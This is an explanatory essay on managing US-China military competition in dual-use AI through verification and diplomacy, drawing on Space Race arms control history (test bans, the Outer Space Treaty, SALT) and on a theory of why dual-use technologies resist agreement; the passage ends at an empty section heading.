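# Dual-use AI and the case for combining technical and diplomatic means to manage military competition

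## What dual-use AI is and what the great powers are competing over

Dual-use artificial intelligence (AI) serves both civilian and military purposes. The United States and China lead the world in developing it, and each regards the other as its main military competitor in the field. The competition is hard to contain because armies want largely the same chips, data centres and models that banks, hospitals and software firms already use. It is unclear whether the two governments could still manage the military side by combining diplomatic agreements with technical checks on whether each side is keeping them. The United States and the Soviet Union had partial success with a similar approach during the Space Race.

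### One model, many users

"Dual-use" is a broad term. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, traces it to the nuclear debates of the early Cold War and applies it to a spectrum of products. Commercial cloud services that also run military systems are at the civilian end. Language models that armed forces adapt for intelligence analysis, command and targeting are further along. Bego points out that even the software that steers a drone to its target might help an oil company monitor an installation that is hard for its staff to reach.

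The difficulty of separating military from civilian AI is clearest with general-purpose language models, programs that have learned from enormous amounts of text to write, reason and produce code. A clerk asks a model to draft a letter. A security engineer uses it to find flaws in a company's software and repair them, and an intruder could run the same search to break in. An intelligence analyst has it summarize intercepted messages, and a planning officer has it compare ways of moving a brigade across a river. The model can be the same file in every case. Only the instructions, the data and the surrounding software differ, and an outsider sees none of these. Arms control scholars call the ease of telling military from civilian use distinguishability, and general-purpose language models have very little of it.

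The American armed forces already work this way. The Air Force's Personnel Center announced that versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the military's own AI platform, in September 2026. The platform is one of seven priority projects in a strategy issued in January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In the strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promises leading commercial models to three million civilian and military staff at every classification level, and wants each new model in service within 30 days of its public release. Another project is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Two more apply AI agents to office routines and to battle management, from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

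### Chips, compute, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training or running AI models. It performs many simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor handles a few complicated ones in turn. Data centres link thousands of these chips. Few firms can design the best AI chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so the United States has tried to slow China's AI development by restricting their export.

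Compute is the processing power needed to train or run a model. To train a model, a developer repeatedly passes text or other data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Inference is running the finished model to get outputs. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. By this rule, training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, roughly sixty billion times as many as the 2 × 10^15 it takes to generate a thousand-token answer.

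A large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, usually in a few big buildings that draw a lot of electricity. Once it ends, the developer can copy the model to any number of places and run each copy on a small fraction of those chips. Most military use happens after training. An agreement's rules about training would therefore cover a small number of very large sites, whereas its rules about use would have to cover every place the copies run.

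### The vocabulary of agreements

Arms control means agreed limits on making, holding or using weapons, or the materials and equipment needed to produce them. The New START treaty of 2010, for instance, capped the deployed strategic nuclear warheads of the United States and Russia at 1,550 each. Verification means checking whether a party follows an agreed rule. Under New START, each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year.

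A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a notification, a hotline or a code of conduct, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without restricting the weapons themselves. The best-known example is the direct line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their messages travelled.

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The second state arms in reply, the first takes this as proof of hostility, and both end up spending more for less security, though neither meant to attack. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University finds this pattern in military AI but doubts that it fully explains the competition. In a pure security dilemma, both sides want only to keep what they have, but Qi argues that China and the United States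 each also hope to use the new technology to change the balance in their own favour. If Qi is right, reassurance can reduce some of the fear behind the competition but won't remove either side's ambition to gain an advantage.

### The competition in late 2026

The most visible American step came on 30 September 2026, when Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It is to be a combatant command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027 and is to spread autonomous warfare through all the services, according to *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), Newsroom America's version of the department's release. The United States has 11 combatant commands. The last new one, for space, dates from 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Myers and Tucker (2026) added in October, in *Hegseth, service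 secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, that each service will set up its own component.

The command is still a plan. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department needs legislation from Congress, and that an interim team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare by bringing front-line troops and engineers together in short cycles of trial and correction. But the ambition has grown quickly. In April Hegseth had spoken only of a sub-unified command, which would sit beneath an existing one. According to a May analysis by the legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2026), the 2027 budget request proposed about $54 billion for the department's autonomous warfare group, up from roughly $226 million, and nearly $74 billion in total for drones and defences against drones.

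Two wars are behind these sums. In Ukraine, drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, The Korea Times reported. The other war is America's with Iran, which was seven months old at the time of the speech. Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals* describes American forces firing hundreds of expensive interceptors at Iranian missiles and drones, some of which still got through and killed troops. In a June memorandum that Breaking Defense (2026) obtained, Hegseth complained that adversaries together produce millions of unmanned systems a year while the United States fields them slowly. The memorandum, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, put most of the programmes under one office, including the software that lets drones move as a swarm. However, the Army recently ordered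 a Europe-based unit that had specialised in drone warfare to go back to being ordinary infantry.

In June, President Trump added a directive on AI across the national security apparatus. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), it calls for rapid adoption of the most advanced models from several vendors and for new high-security computing facilities. It also requires that fielded systems stay controllable and that lines of accountability stay clear. Trump also ordered that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons be revised within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that those rules date from 2012 and will now be reviewed every year.

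China calls its military AI programme "intelligentization". Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, describes it as the step after "informatization", in which the People's Liberation Army (PLA) built its forces around information networks. The PLA now wants AI and automation to drive those forces. It is pursuing both steps at once, with milestones in 2027, its centenary, and 2035, when it is due to complete its basic modernization. Chinese writers speak of "overtaking on a curve", meaning that a change of technology lets a country that is behind pass the leader. The applications Yuan lists include decision aids for commanders, uncrewed vehicles on land, in the air and under water, and robot dogs running on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Yuan judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is closing the gap fast.

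Private companies do much of the work on both sides. China has a policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian firms and laboratories contribute to defence. The United States relies on contracts and, increasingly, on people from industry. Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the arms maker Anduril, are to help direct Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Its report is due on 28 January 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Bego cites an estimate that defence start-ups in America and Europe raised $7.7 billion of venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than twice the total for 2024. Hegseth's January strategy requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", so companies that sign them can set few rules of their own. Bego treats a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic as a warning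 to the rest of the industry. The reliance on private companies also creates a problem for diplomats, because a promise about military AI would bind governments, while firms hold the technology.

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but Russia has no developer of advanced models to match the American and Chinese ones, and sanctions limit its access to the best chips. It does have years of experience with drones in combat and a nuclear arsenal as large as America's. In late 2025 it set up a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. An agreement on training advanced models could probably work without Russia for some time, but an agreement on autonomous weapons or on AI in nuclear command would be seriously incomplete without it.

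### Three different fears

Fear of a rival's lead drives most of the spending. Hegseth's strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and treats moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning systems that do not behave quite as their makers intended. Qi sees the same pressure in both countries. Each reads the other's deployments as a threat and spends more to keep up, and neither is willing to look weak. This fear sets the two governments directly against each other, because evidence that one is ahead reassures that government and alarms the other.

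Both sides worry about accidents and escalation at machine speed. If one side's software misreads a radar track as an attack and recommends a response, the other side's software could detect that response and recommend one of its own, turning a local mistake into a battle before the commanders have spoken to each other. Qi's version of the argument is based on how such systems work rather than on a recorded case, but waiting for a case would be dangerous where nuclear weapons are involved. Chinese analysts whom Yuan surveys fear that American AI could find China's missile launchers and submarines by sifting surveillance data. A state that doubts whether its nuclear forces would survive a first strike has a reason to use them early. The fear of accidents is therefore linked to the fear of a rival's lead, since the surveillance that worries Beijing is an advantage that Washington would be reluctant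 to give up.

The third fear is that the technology will spread to non-state groups, such as terrorists and criminals. In the Quantico speech, Hegseth attributed the proliferation of low-cost precision strikes to cheap compute, "superintelligence" (apparently meaning today's advanced AI) and commercial manufacturing, all of which are also available to non-state groups. AI models can spread even more easily. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, or a thief copies them, anyone with enough chips can run it, and no government can recall it. Washington and Beijing have a common interest in preventing this, but because their promises to each other do not bind militias, they would have to act through the companies that hold the models and those that sell the chips.

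### What "managing" the competition could mean

The word "manage" covers at least three aims, and the case for combining technical checks with diplomacy may be strong for one and weak for another.

Reducing accidents is the most modest aim. Each side tells the other more, and sooner, when something goes wrong, and neither has to give up a weapon or slow a programme. Verification matters less than it does for other aims, because a state that honestly reports a malfunction is mostly protecting itself, although a state could also use the channel to mislead. Qi favours such measures but warns that seeing a common danger does not by itself break a cycle of suspicion.

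Limits on some uses of AI go further. In late 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over nuclear weapons, and similar promises could cover other weapons or targets. Such promises are easy to make but hard to check, because the evidence is in secret software and its operators' habits. Qi adds that AI enters strategic decisions at many points, from sorting intelligence and drafting options to the decision to launch. A government could therefore keep a promise of human control over the launch and still let software shape nearly everything that leads up to it.

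Limits on development, such as a ceiling on the compute that anyone may use to train a model, would directly address the fear of a rival's lead. They would also be the hardest limits for governments to accept. A ceiling on training would restrict the civilian economy as well as the army, and a government that obeyed while its rival cheated could fall badly behind, so neither would accept one without strong verification. Yet these limits may be easier to verify than the promises governments make most readily, because large training runs need chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can count. Inspectors cannot check an officer's intentions or the uses of a copied file in the same way.

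## How technology and diplomacy worked together in the Space Race

The gap between what inspectors can and can't count also mattered in the Space Race, the contest in rocketry and spaceflight that began with the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957. By July 1975, when American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit, the two powers had stopped testing nuclear weapons in the air and in space, promised to keep them out of orbit and agreed not to interfere with each other's spy satellites. Neither government had planned this as a single strategy in which scientists would supply the checks and diplomats the promises. The science helped some agreements and came too late for others, and one lasting promise had almost no verification.

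### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1963

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides study whether they could detect secret nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at first refused, saying a test ban was a political matter, but then agreed. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that July and August. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviets regarded it as a formality before a treaty, while the Americans thought they were finding out whether a treaty was possible.

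The experts could easily detect tests in the air or at sea, because these release debris and pressure waves that instruments pick up at great distances. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, as does an earthquake. The experts hoped to tell the two apart by the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move down at some of them. The Western team wanted clear readings from five stations for each event, and calculated that this would take about 650 stations worldwide for explosions as small as one kiloton (1,000 tons of TNT). The Soviets proposed about 100 stations.

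The conference agreed on a network of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, meant to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. That still left 20 to 100 doubtful events a year that would need on-site inspection. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account from the CIA's files, Scoville counts three Soviet concessions: air-sampling flights over Soviet territory with foreign observers aboard, 15 to 20 manned posts inside the country, and inspection in principle. Many American delegates had arrived suspecting that Moscow wanted a ban it could cheat on, but those Scoville spoke to had changed their minds. The conference never resolved who could order an inspection, as the West wanted one for every suspicious event and the Soviets wanted a veto.

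In January 1959 the Americans announced that new test data from Nevada had shown the calculation was wrong, and that the network would reach 90% only at about 20 kilotons. Then Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that setting off a bomb in a big enough cavern might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. The Soviet delegates asked why the United States, if it wanted a ban, was paying people to find ways around it.

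The same doubts led to Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear explosions. The programme was needed because, as *VELA UNIFORM, the Nation's Quest for Better Detection of Underground Nuclear Explosions* records, the United States would not agree to a treaty at the time without an effective system for policing it. National support for American seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. A government panel recommended about $18 million a year for better instruments and research, and the government spent at that level. The programme included a network of about 125 standard seismographs, most of them outside the United States.

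The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union ended this moratorium in September 1961 with a huge series of tests it had clearly been preparing for some time. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists several problems in the test-ban talks, including doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to look better than the other in public.

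The talks shrank to an argument over a number. Washington had asked for 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil and came down to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three. An official history released by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025) records a last Western offer, in April 1963, of seven inspections and seven automatic seismic stations. The Soviets would not go above three stations. (Accounts such as that of ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, in which Moscow would accept only a ban without verification, leave out these offers.)

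That summer the negotiators dropped underground tests from the proposed ban. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and its five articles don't mention verification. Each side relied on its own tools for watching the other from outside, such as seismometers and satellites, which diplomats call national technical means. The United States launched a series of satellites, also called Vela, to look for radiation from nuclear explosions in space.

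Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales show that the dispute over inspections rested partly on bad estimates. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look just like five-kiloton explosions. The true figure was about zero. Seismologists found in the early 1960s that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions with equally strong P-waves, so comparing the two kinds of wave is a good way to tell earthquakes from explosions. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard Washington had wanted in 1963.

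Writing technical terms into a treaty too early also carried a risk. In 1960 both sides were ready to set the limit for underground tests at seismic magnitude 4.75, which American experts took to mean about 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for the Nevada test site and *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. The 4.75 limit would therefore have allowed tests of about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 in Kazakhstan.

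Better seismology might not have saved the wider ban, though. Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for it even if Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the partial treaty only if extensive underground testing continued.

### Weapons in orbit, 1962 to 1967

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific, damaging or destroying eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) uses declassified papers to show how Washington came to accept a ban on nuclear weapons in space. A committee of diplomats, defence officials and intelligence officers at first unanimously advised Kennedy to oppose a ban, because the United States could not detect a warhead in orbit and foreign inspectors near its spacecraft might expose its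 secret spy satellites. Kennedy overruled them and asked whether Washington had to insist on inspection in every case.

The Soviet Union was just as wary of inspectors. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat admitted this privately to Raymond Garthoff of the State Department, who replied that the United States wouldn't insist on inspections. The following month the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit.

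The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made the promise binding. Under Article IV (the FAA's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* has the full text), the parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. Article XII opens installations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors from other parties, on a basis of reciprocity and with advance notice. Nobody had a base there. Spacecraft in Earth orbit, where a hidden bomb was likelier, have no such rule. American negotiators even had orders to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement, according to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*

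The Joint Chiefs warned in 1966 that the United States could not verify whether a satellite carried a weapon of mass destruction. The Johnson administration answered that it didn't need to find every bomb, because a single one in orbit would not upset the balance with the Soviet Union. A force large enough to do so would need many launches and much supporting activity, which American radars and satellites would detect. This lower standard of verification is sensible where small-scale cheating gains little.

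The Soviet Union was testing a missile designed to put a warhead into an orbital path over the southern hemisphere, avoiding American radar, and bring it down before it completed an orbit. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, dates one successful test to two days before the signing of the Outer Space Treaty. The United States detected the tests without difficulty but preferred not to call them a violation. In November 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced that they broke no rule, because the vehicles had carried no warhead and had not completed an orbit, and because the treaty did not forbid development. State Department officials objected that nothing in the text required a full orbit. They lost the argument, largely because the administration needed Soviet help with the nuclear nonproliferation treaty. *The Space Review* records that Moscow deployed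 the system in 1968.

Historians disagree about the treaty's value. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, Hal Brands credits it with laying the groundwork for later agreements, whereas Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping weapons out of space. Many scholars think the superpowers gave up orbital bombs because ground-based missiles worked better and cost less. If so, the ban held mainly because neither side had much to gain by breaking it, and it gives little reason to expect similar promises to hold for a weapon that militaries badly want.

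Article IV still has no verification mechanism. In 2024 the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. President Putin denied it, and the treaty has no procedure for settling the dispute. Porteous argues that the technical obstacles of the 1960s have gone and only political ones remain. Experts at a meeting in May 2026 were more cautious, and several thought checks in orbit difficult but increasingly feasible, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026). Some methods take longer when the inspecting satellite is further from its target, so they work best when the other side cooperates.

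### Spy satellites and the agreements of 1972

The satellites that made the next agreements possible were first built for spying. The first successful American mission, in August 1960, was part of the Corona programme, whose satellites photographed large areas and dropped the film back to Earth in capsules. From 1963, Gambit satellites took close-up pictures of the sites Corona had found. After the first flights, the Soviet Union tried to have the UN outlaw satellite reconnaissance, according to a memorandum released by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American satellites. By July 1963, Khrushchev had reportedly admitted that satellites could be used to inspect disarmament.

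Missile silos are large, fixed and slow to build. By 1968 American analysts trusted satellite photographs enough to report flatly that the Soviet Union had built no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that this confidence allowed Washington to enter negotiations without asking for inspectors on Soviet soil. The Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* also mentions intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement from outside the other country's territory.

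In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines for five years. Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, reproduced by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, each side was to use its own national technical means to check compliance. Neither could interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal things from them. Article V of the Interim Agreement set the same rules. The Soviet Union, which had tried to ban spy satellites twelve years earlier, thus agreed not to interfere with them when they were checking the agreements.

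Secrecy complicated the use of satellites to verify treaties. In 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, proposed a separate, openly acknowledged satellite solely to verify treaties, but the administration rejected the idea. The term "national technical means" let both governments refer to their satellites in a public treaty without admitting what they were. The United States did not officially acknowledge its photographic satellites until 1978.

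The period came closest to a combined strategy once talks were expected and the needs of diplomacy began to shape the technology. To save money, the Nixon administration had cancelled Hexagon, a new satellite that would combine Corona's coverage with Gambit's detail. Officials restored it after CIA papers showed that the American negotiating proposals depended on its pictures. The NRO also estimated the cost of monitoring several possible treaties. It found that the most demanding case would need six launches a year each of Hexagon and Gambit instead of four, for an extra $144 million.

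Combining technology and diplomacy failed to limit multiple warheads. Both powers were developing missiles that could each carry several warheads and send them to separate targets, and American officials considered a ban on testing them. A simple rule against releasing several objects in space would also have covered American spy satellites, which dropped film capsules, and Hexagon would carry four. The NRO compared weight, drag, propulsion, and the time and place of release, but found no difference that an outside observer could rely on to distinguish the warheads from the capsules. Officials also feared that a ban would bind only the United States, because Congress would never pay for secret tests while Moscow could carry them out.

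The 1972 agreements therefore limited the number of launchers but not the number of warheads. The American Minuteman III missile already carried three warheads. Article IV of the Interim Agreement (text provided by NTI) expressly allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that the limits on offensive weapons could not keep up with the technology. According to a declassified NRO analysis, limits on the quality of weapons are usually harder to verify than limits on their number, and the features satellites could check were a shrinking share of those that mattered for stability.

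Experts were too pessimistic about seismology in 1959, whereas expectations for satellites were too high. By 1970, NRO officials worried that negotiators expected more than the satellites could deliver.

### Apollo-Soyuz and the weapons it left alone

The July 1975 handshake in orbit between an astronaut and a cosmonaut is the period's best-known image and the one least related to verification. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the mission, describes exploratory talks as early as March 1962, when Hugh Dryden of NASA met the Soviet academician Anatoli Blagonravov in New York after Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged letters. For years the talks led only to modest projects, such as sharing weather data. In May 1972, two days before the arms agreements, the two countries agreed to dock two crewed spacecraft.

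Earlier docking gear had a probe on one craft and a socket on the other. For the joint Apollo-Soyuz mission, engineers designed a ring with three guide plates that was essentially the same on both craft, so either could take the active role in docking. They agreed on the dimensions and forces where the rings met, and each country then built its own mechanism. Because Apollo's crew breathed pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure and the Soyuz crew breathed ordinary air at a much higher pressure, the Americans also built an airlock module to go between the craft.

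American critics worried that Soviet engineers would learn valuable technology from the project. The shared interface partly addressed this, because each side had to explain only the parts that connected and anything that affected the crews' safety. The Soviet Union also had to be more open. When a Soyuz failed on its way to orbit in April 1975, Soviet officials told NASA about it and explained why the joint mission's rocket was different. American astronauts also became the first Americans to see the launch site at Baikonur. Diplomats gained a working relationship between two secretive programmes, though it soon lapsed. The two countries' spacecraft next docked in 1995, using a descendant of the same mechanism.

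In February 1976, seven months after the handshake, the Soviet Union resumed tests of a weapon for destroying satellites. The United States had kept nuclear-armed interceptors for the same purpose in the 1960s, and in 1985 it shot down one of its own satellites with a missile fired from a fighter aircraft. None of this broke the agreements. The 1972 texts forbid interfering with satellites that verify compliance, but they do not forbid building or testing a weapon that could destroy them. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* points out that the Outer Space Treaty does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space.

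Aaron Bateman found in declassified files that the Pentagon used reconnaissance satellites partly to gain a military edge, which encouraged the development of weapons against them. *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), from the Elliott School of International Affairs, summarises his research. Historians had long regarded the satellites as a calming influence. Despite the development of these weapons, the Secure World Foundation judges that the promises of non-interference did more to shape conduct in space than the Outer Space Treaty did.

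### Does the comparison with AI hold?

Many people doubt that the Space Race is a useful guide to AI. In *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center think tank, Scott objects to describing AI development as a race at all. The Space Race had two contestants and clear milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon. AI improves continuously, in many places at once, with no finish line to determine a winner. Scott fears that talk of winning discourages cooperation by making governments treat AI as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

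This is a good argument against copying the race to the Moon, but a weaker one against following the arms agreements, because the nuclear competition had no finish line either. Whether those agreements are a useful precedent depends on more practical differences.

Visibility matters most. The Cold War agreements that worked best covered things an outsider could detect, such as a silo or an explosion in the atmosphere. Satellites can photograph a large AI data centre, but the picture won't show what its chips are computing. In this respect, military AI resembles a disguised bomb in orbit, which negotiators banned without verification, and the extra warheads under a missile's nose cone, which they left out.

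The number of parties also matters. In 1962, two countries operated all the satellites. Even so, France and China refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and China kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere until 1980. An agreement on the most advanced AI could start with the United States and China, but it would do little about models that developers have already published.

During the Space Race, governments owned the rockets, warheads and satellites, so the leaders who signed treaties could order compliance directly. Most advanced AI, however, is built by private companies. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty offers a precedent, because it makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. A treaty on AI could include a similar clause, but each government would then need the laws and staff to supervise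 its own industry.

Treaties can also be too slow to keep up with technology. The 1972 agreements took two and a half years to negotiate, and missiles with multiple warheads were already making them outdated when they were signed. The Pentagon's target for fielding new AI models is 30 days, so a treaty that named particular models or abilities would be out of date almost at once. A treaty that counted chips or buildings would last longer because those take years to replace.

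AI's civilian value may be the hardest difference to get around. Scott notes that the Space Race mainly affected aerospace and telecommunications, whereas AI is expected to change every part of the economy. Countries could give up nuclear weapons in orbit without affecting factories or hospitals. Space technology was also dual-use, since much the same rocket could launch a satellite or a warhead, but negotiators restricted particular deployments and left rocketry alone. The same approach to AI would restrict certain military uses and leave chips and training alone, even though chips and training are easier to inspect.

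Supporters of a combined strategy can accept all this and still argue from the Cold War that research on verification should begin before there is a treaty. Vela was under way four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites for almost a decade when the arms talks opened in 1969. If scientists had started the seismology research in 1950, the negotiators of 1963 would have had better data, though they might still not have agreed. Even when Vela's methods were good enough, the governments kept testing, and there was no comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996.

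The reply is weak on the question of who pays. American intelligence agencies wanted to know about Soviet tests and missiles, so the seismographs and satellites would have been worth the money even without a treaty. The same is true today of satellite pictures of a rival's data centres. But equipment that works only with the other side's consent, such as a monitoring device inside its buildings, is of no use for spying. Governments would have to pay for it years in advance, for an agreement that might never be reached.

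## Why dual-use technologies are hard to limit by agreement

Cost is one obstacle to placing monitoring equipment in another country's buildings. Another is that the equipment, and the people who service it, may reveal things the host wants to keep secret. Two theories from political science explain why this risk stops some agreements and not others. One is about the technology governments want to limit, and the other is about the inspections they would need.

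### Distinguishability and integration

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so being dual-use can't explain why governments managed to limit battleships but not drones. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to two properties that vary between technologies.

Distinguishability is the ease of telling military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether its military and civilian versions are made by the same process, how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly an owner could convert one version into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, but a germ culture in a vaccine plant may be identical to one in a weapons laboratory. When distinguishability is low, a state needs much more information to detect cheating on an agreement.

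Integration is how widely a state's economy and armed forces use a technology. High integration makes inspection dangerous for the host, because an inspector checking one use can learn about many others. To verify a ban on armed drones, for example, inspectors would have to visit factories that make civilian ones. There they could study power systems worth copying, or work out how many military drones the country could build in a war and which factories to bomb first. Uranium enrichment is less integrated, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns very little about the country's tanks.

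The two properties give four combinations:

| | Few uses (low integration) | Many uses (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since about 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements with restricted inspections or none: warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections: production of nuclear material | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

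Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed category over time. Rockets, for example, became easier to limit. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centres, so American intelligence could tell them apart without inspectors.

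Satellites became harder to limit by agreement. In talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle among the banned systems, since a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it couldn't verify a full ban without inspections, and that inspections would reveal too much about other American space systems. Further talks in the 1980s also failed.

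Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from most other industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors under the planned nonproliferation treaty would steal industrial secrets about reactors. They didn't worry that inspections would expose the rest of their armed forces, and they saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that they were not building a bomb.

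The theory fits these histories well, but the test is weaker than one might expect from 29 cases. Vaynman and Volpe did the rating themselves, and only five cases are in the dead zone. They also set aside other influences, such as the balance of power, to isolate the effect of technology.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Any sign of a system's military purpose would be deep in its code, and a state that showed the code to inspectors might expose many other systems that work in a similar way. This conclusion is extrapolated from 29 cases that include only complete weapons and the vehicles or launchers that carry them. The cases exclude components such as microprocessors and technologies that merely improve other weapons, so they leave out AI chips and much of military AI. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments agree on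 behaviour instead of capabilities, so that each side has to observe only what the other does. But a state could then respond only after the damage was done.

### A ban without inspectors

Governments did reach one arms control agreement in the dead zone, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support for their theory because it has no effective verification. That reading is a little too generous, since the theory would then be right whether or not governments signed a treaty. Still, the convention is the best test of what happens when governments ban a dual-use technology without effective verification.

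The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Britain proposed a treaty, which Moscow opposed until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US House of Representatives, the two superpowers then removed two provisions from the British draft, one banning research and one providing for on-site verification.

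When it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union was beginning a huge expansion of its own biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, which passed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. Under the convention, other countries could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

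The lack of inspections may have harmed the United States in another way. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that historians found American intelligence had spread false stories of a continuing secret American programme. Soviet officials appear to have believed the stories and increased production of an anthrax weapon in response. Even without such stories, a government that had ended its programme would have had no good way to prove it, because there were no inspections.

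The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev tried to end his country's biological weapons programme, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012) conclude in *The Soviet biological weapons program* that Washington and London never obtained clear evidence that he had succeeded. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and ordered its closure, but officials did not obey, according to a historical study quoted in the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*.

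From 1995, negotiators tried to add inspections to the convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger military and commercial secrets and still be unlikely to catch violators. Vaynman and Volpe would predict both problems for a technology that is widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish. The convention still has no formal verification system.

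### Where civilian and military AI become confused

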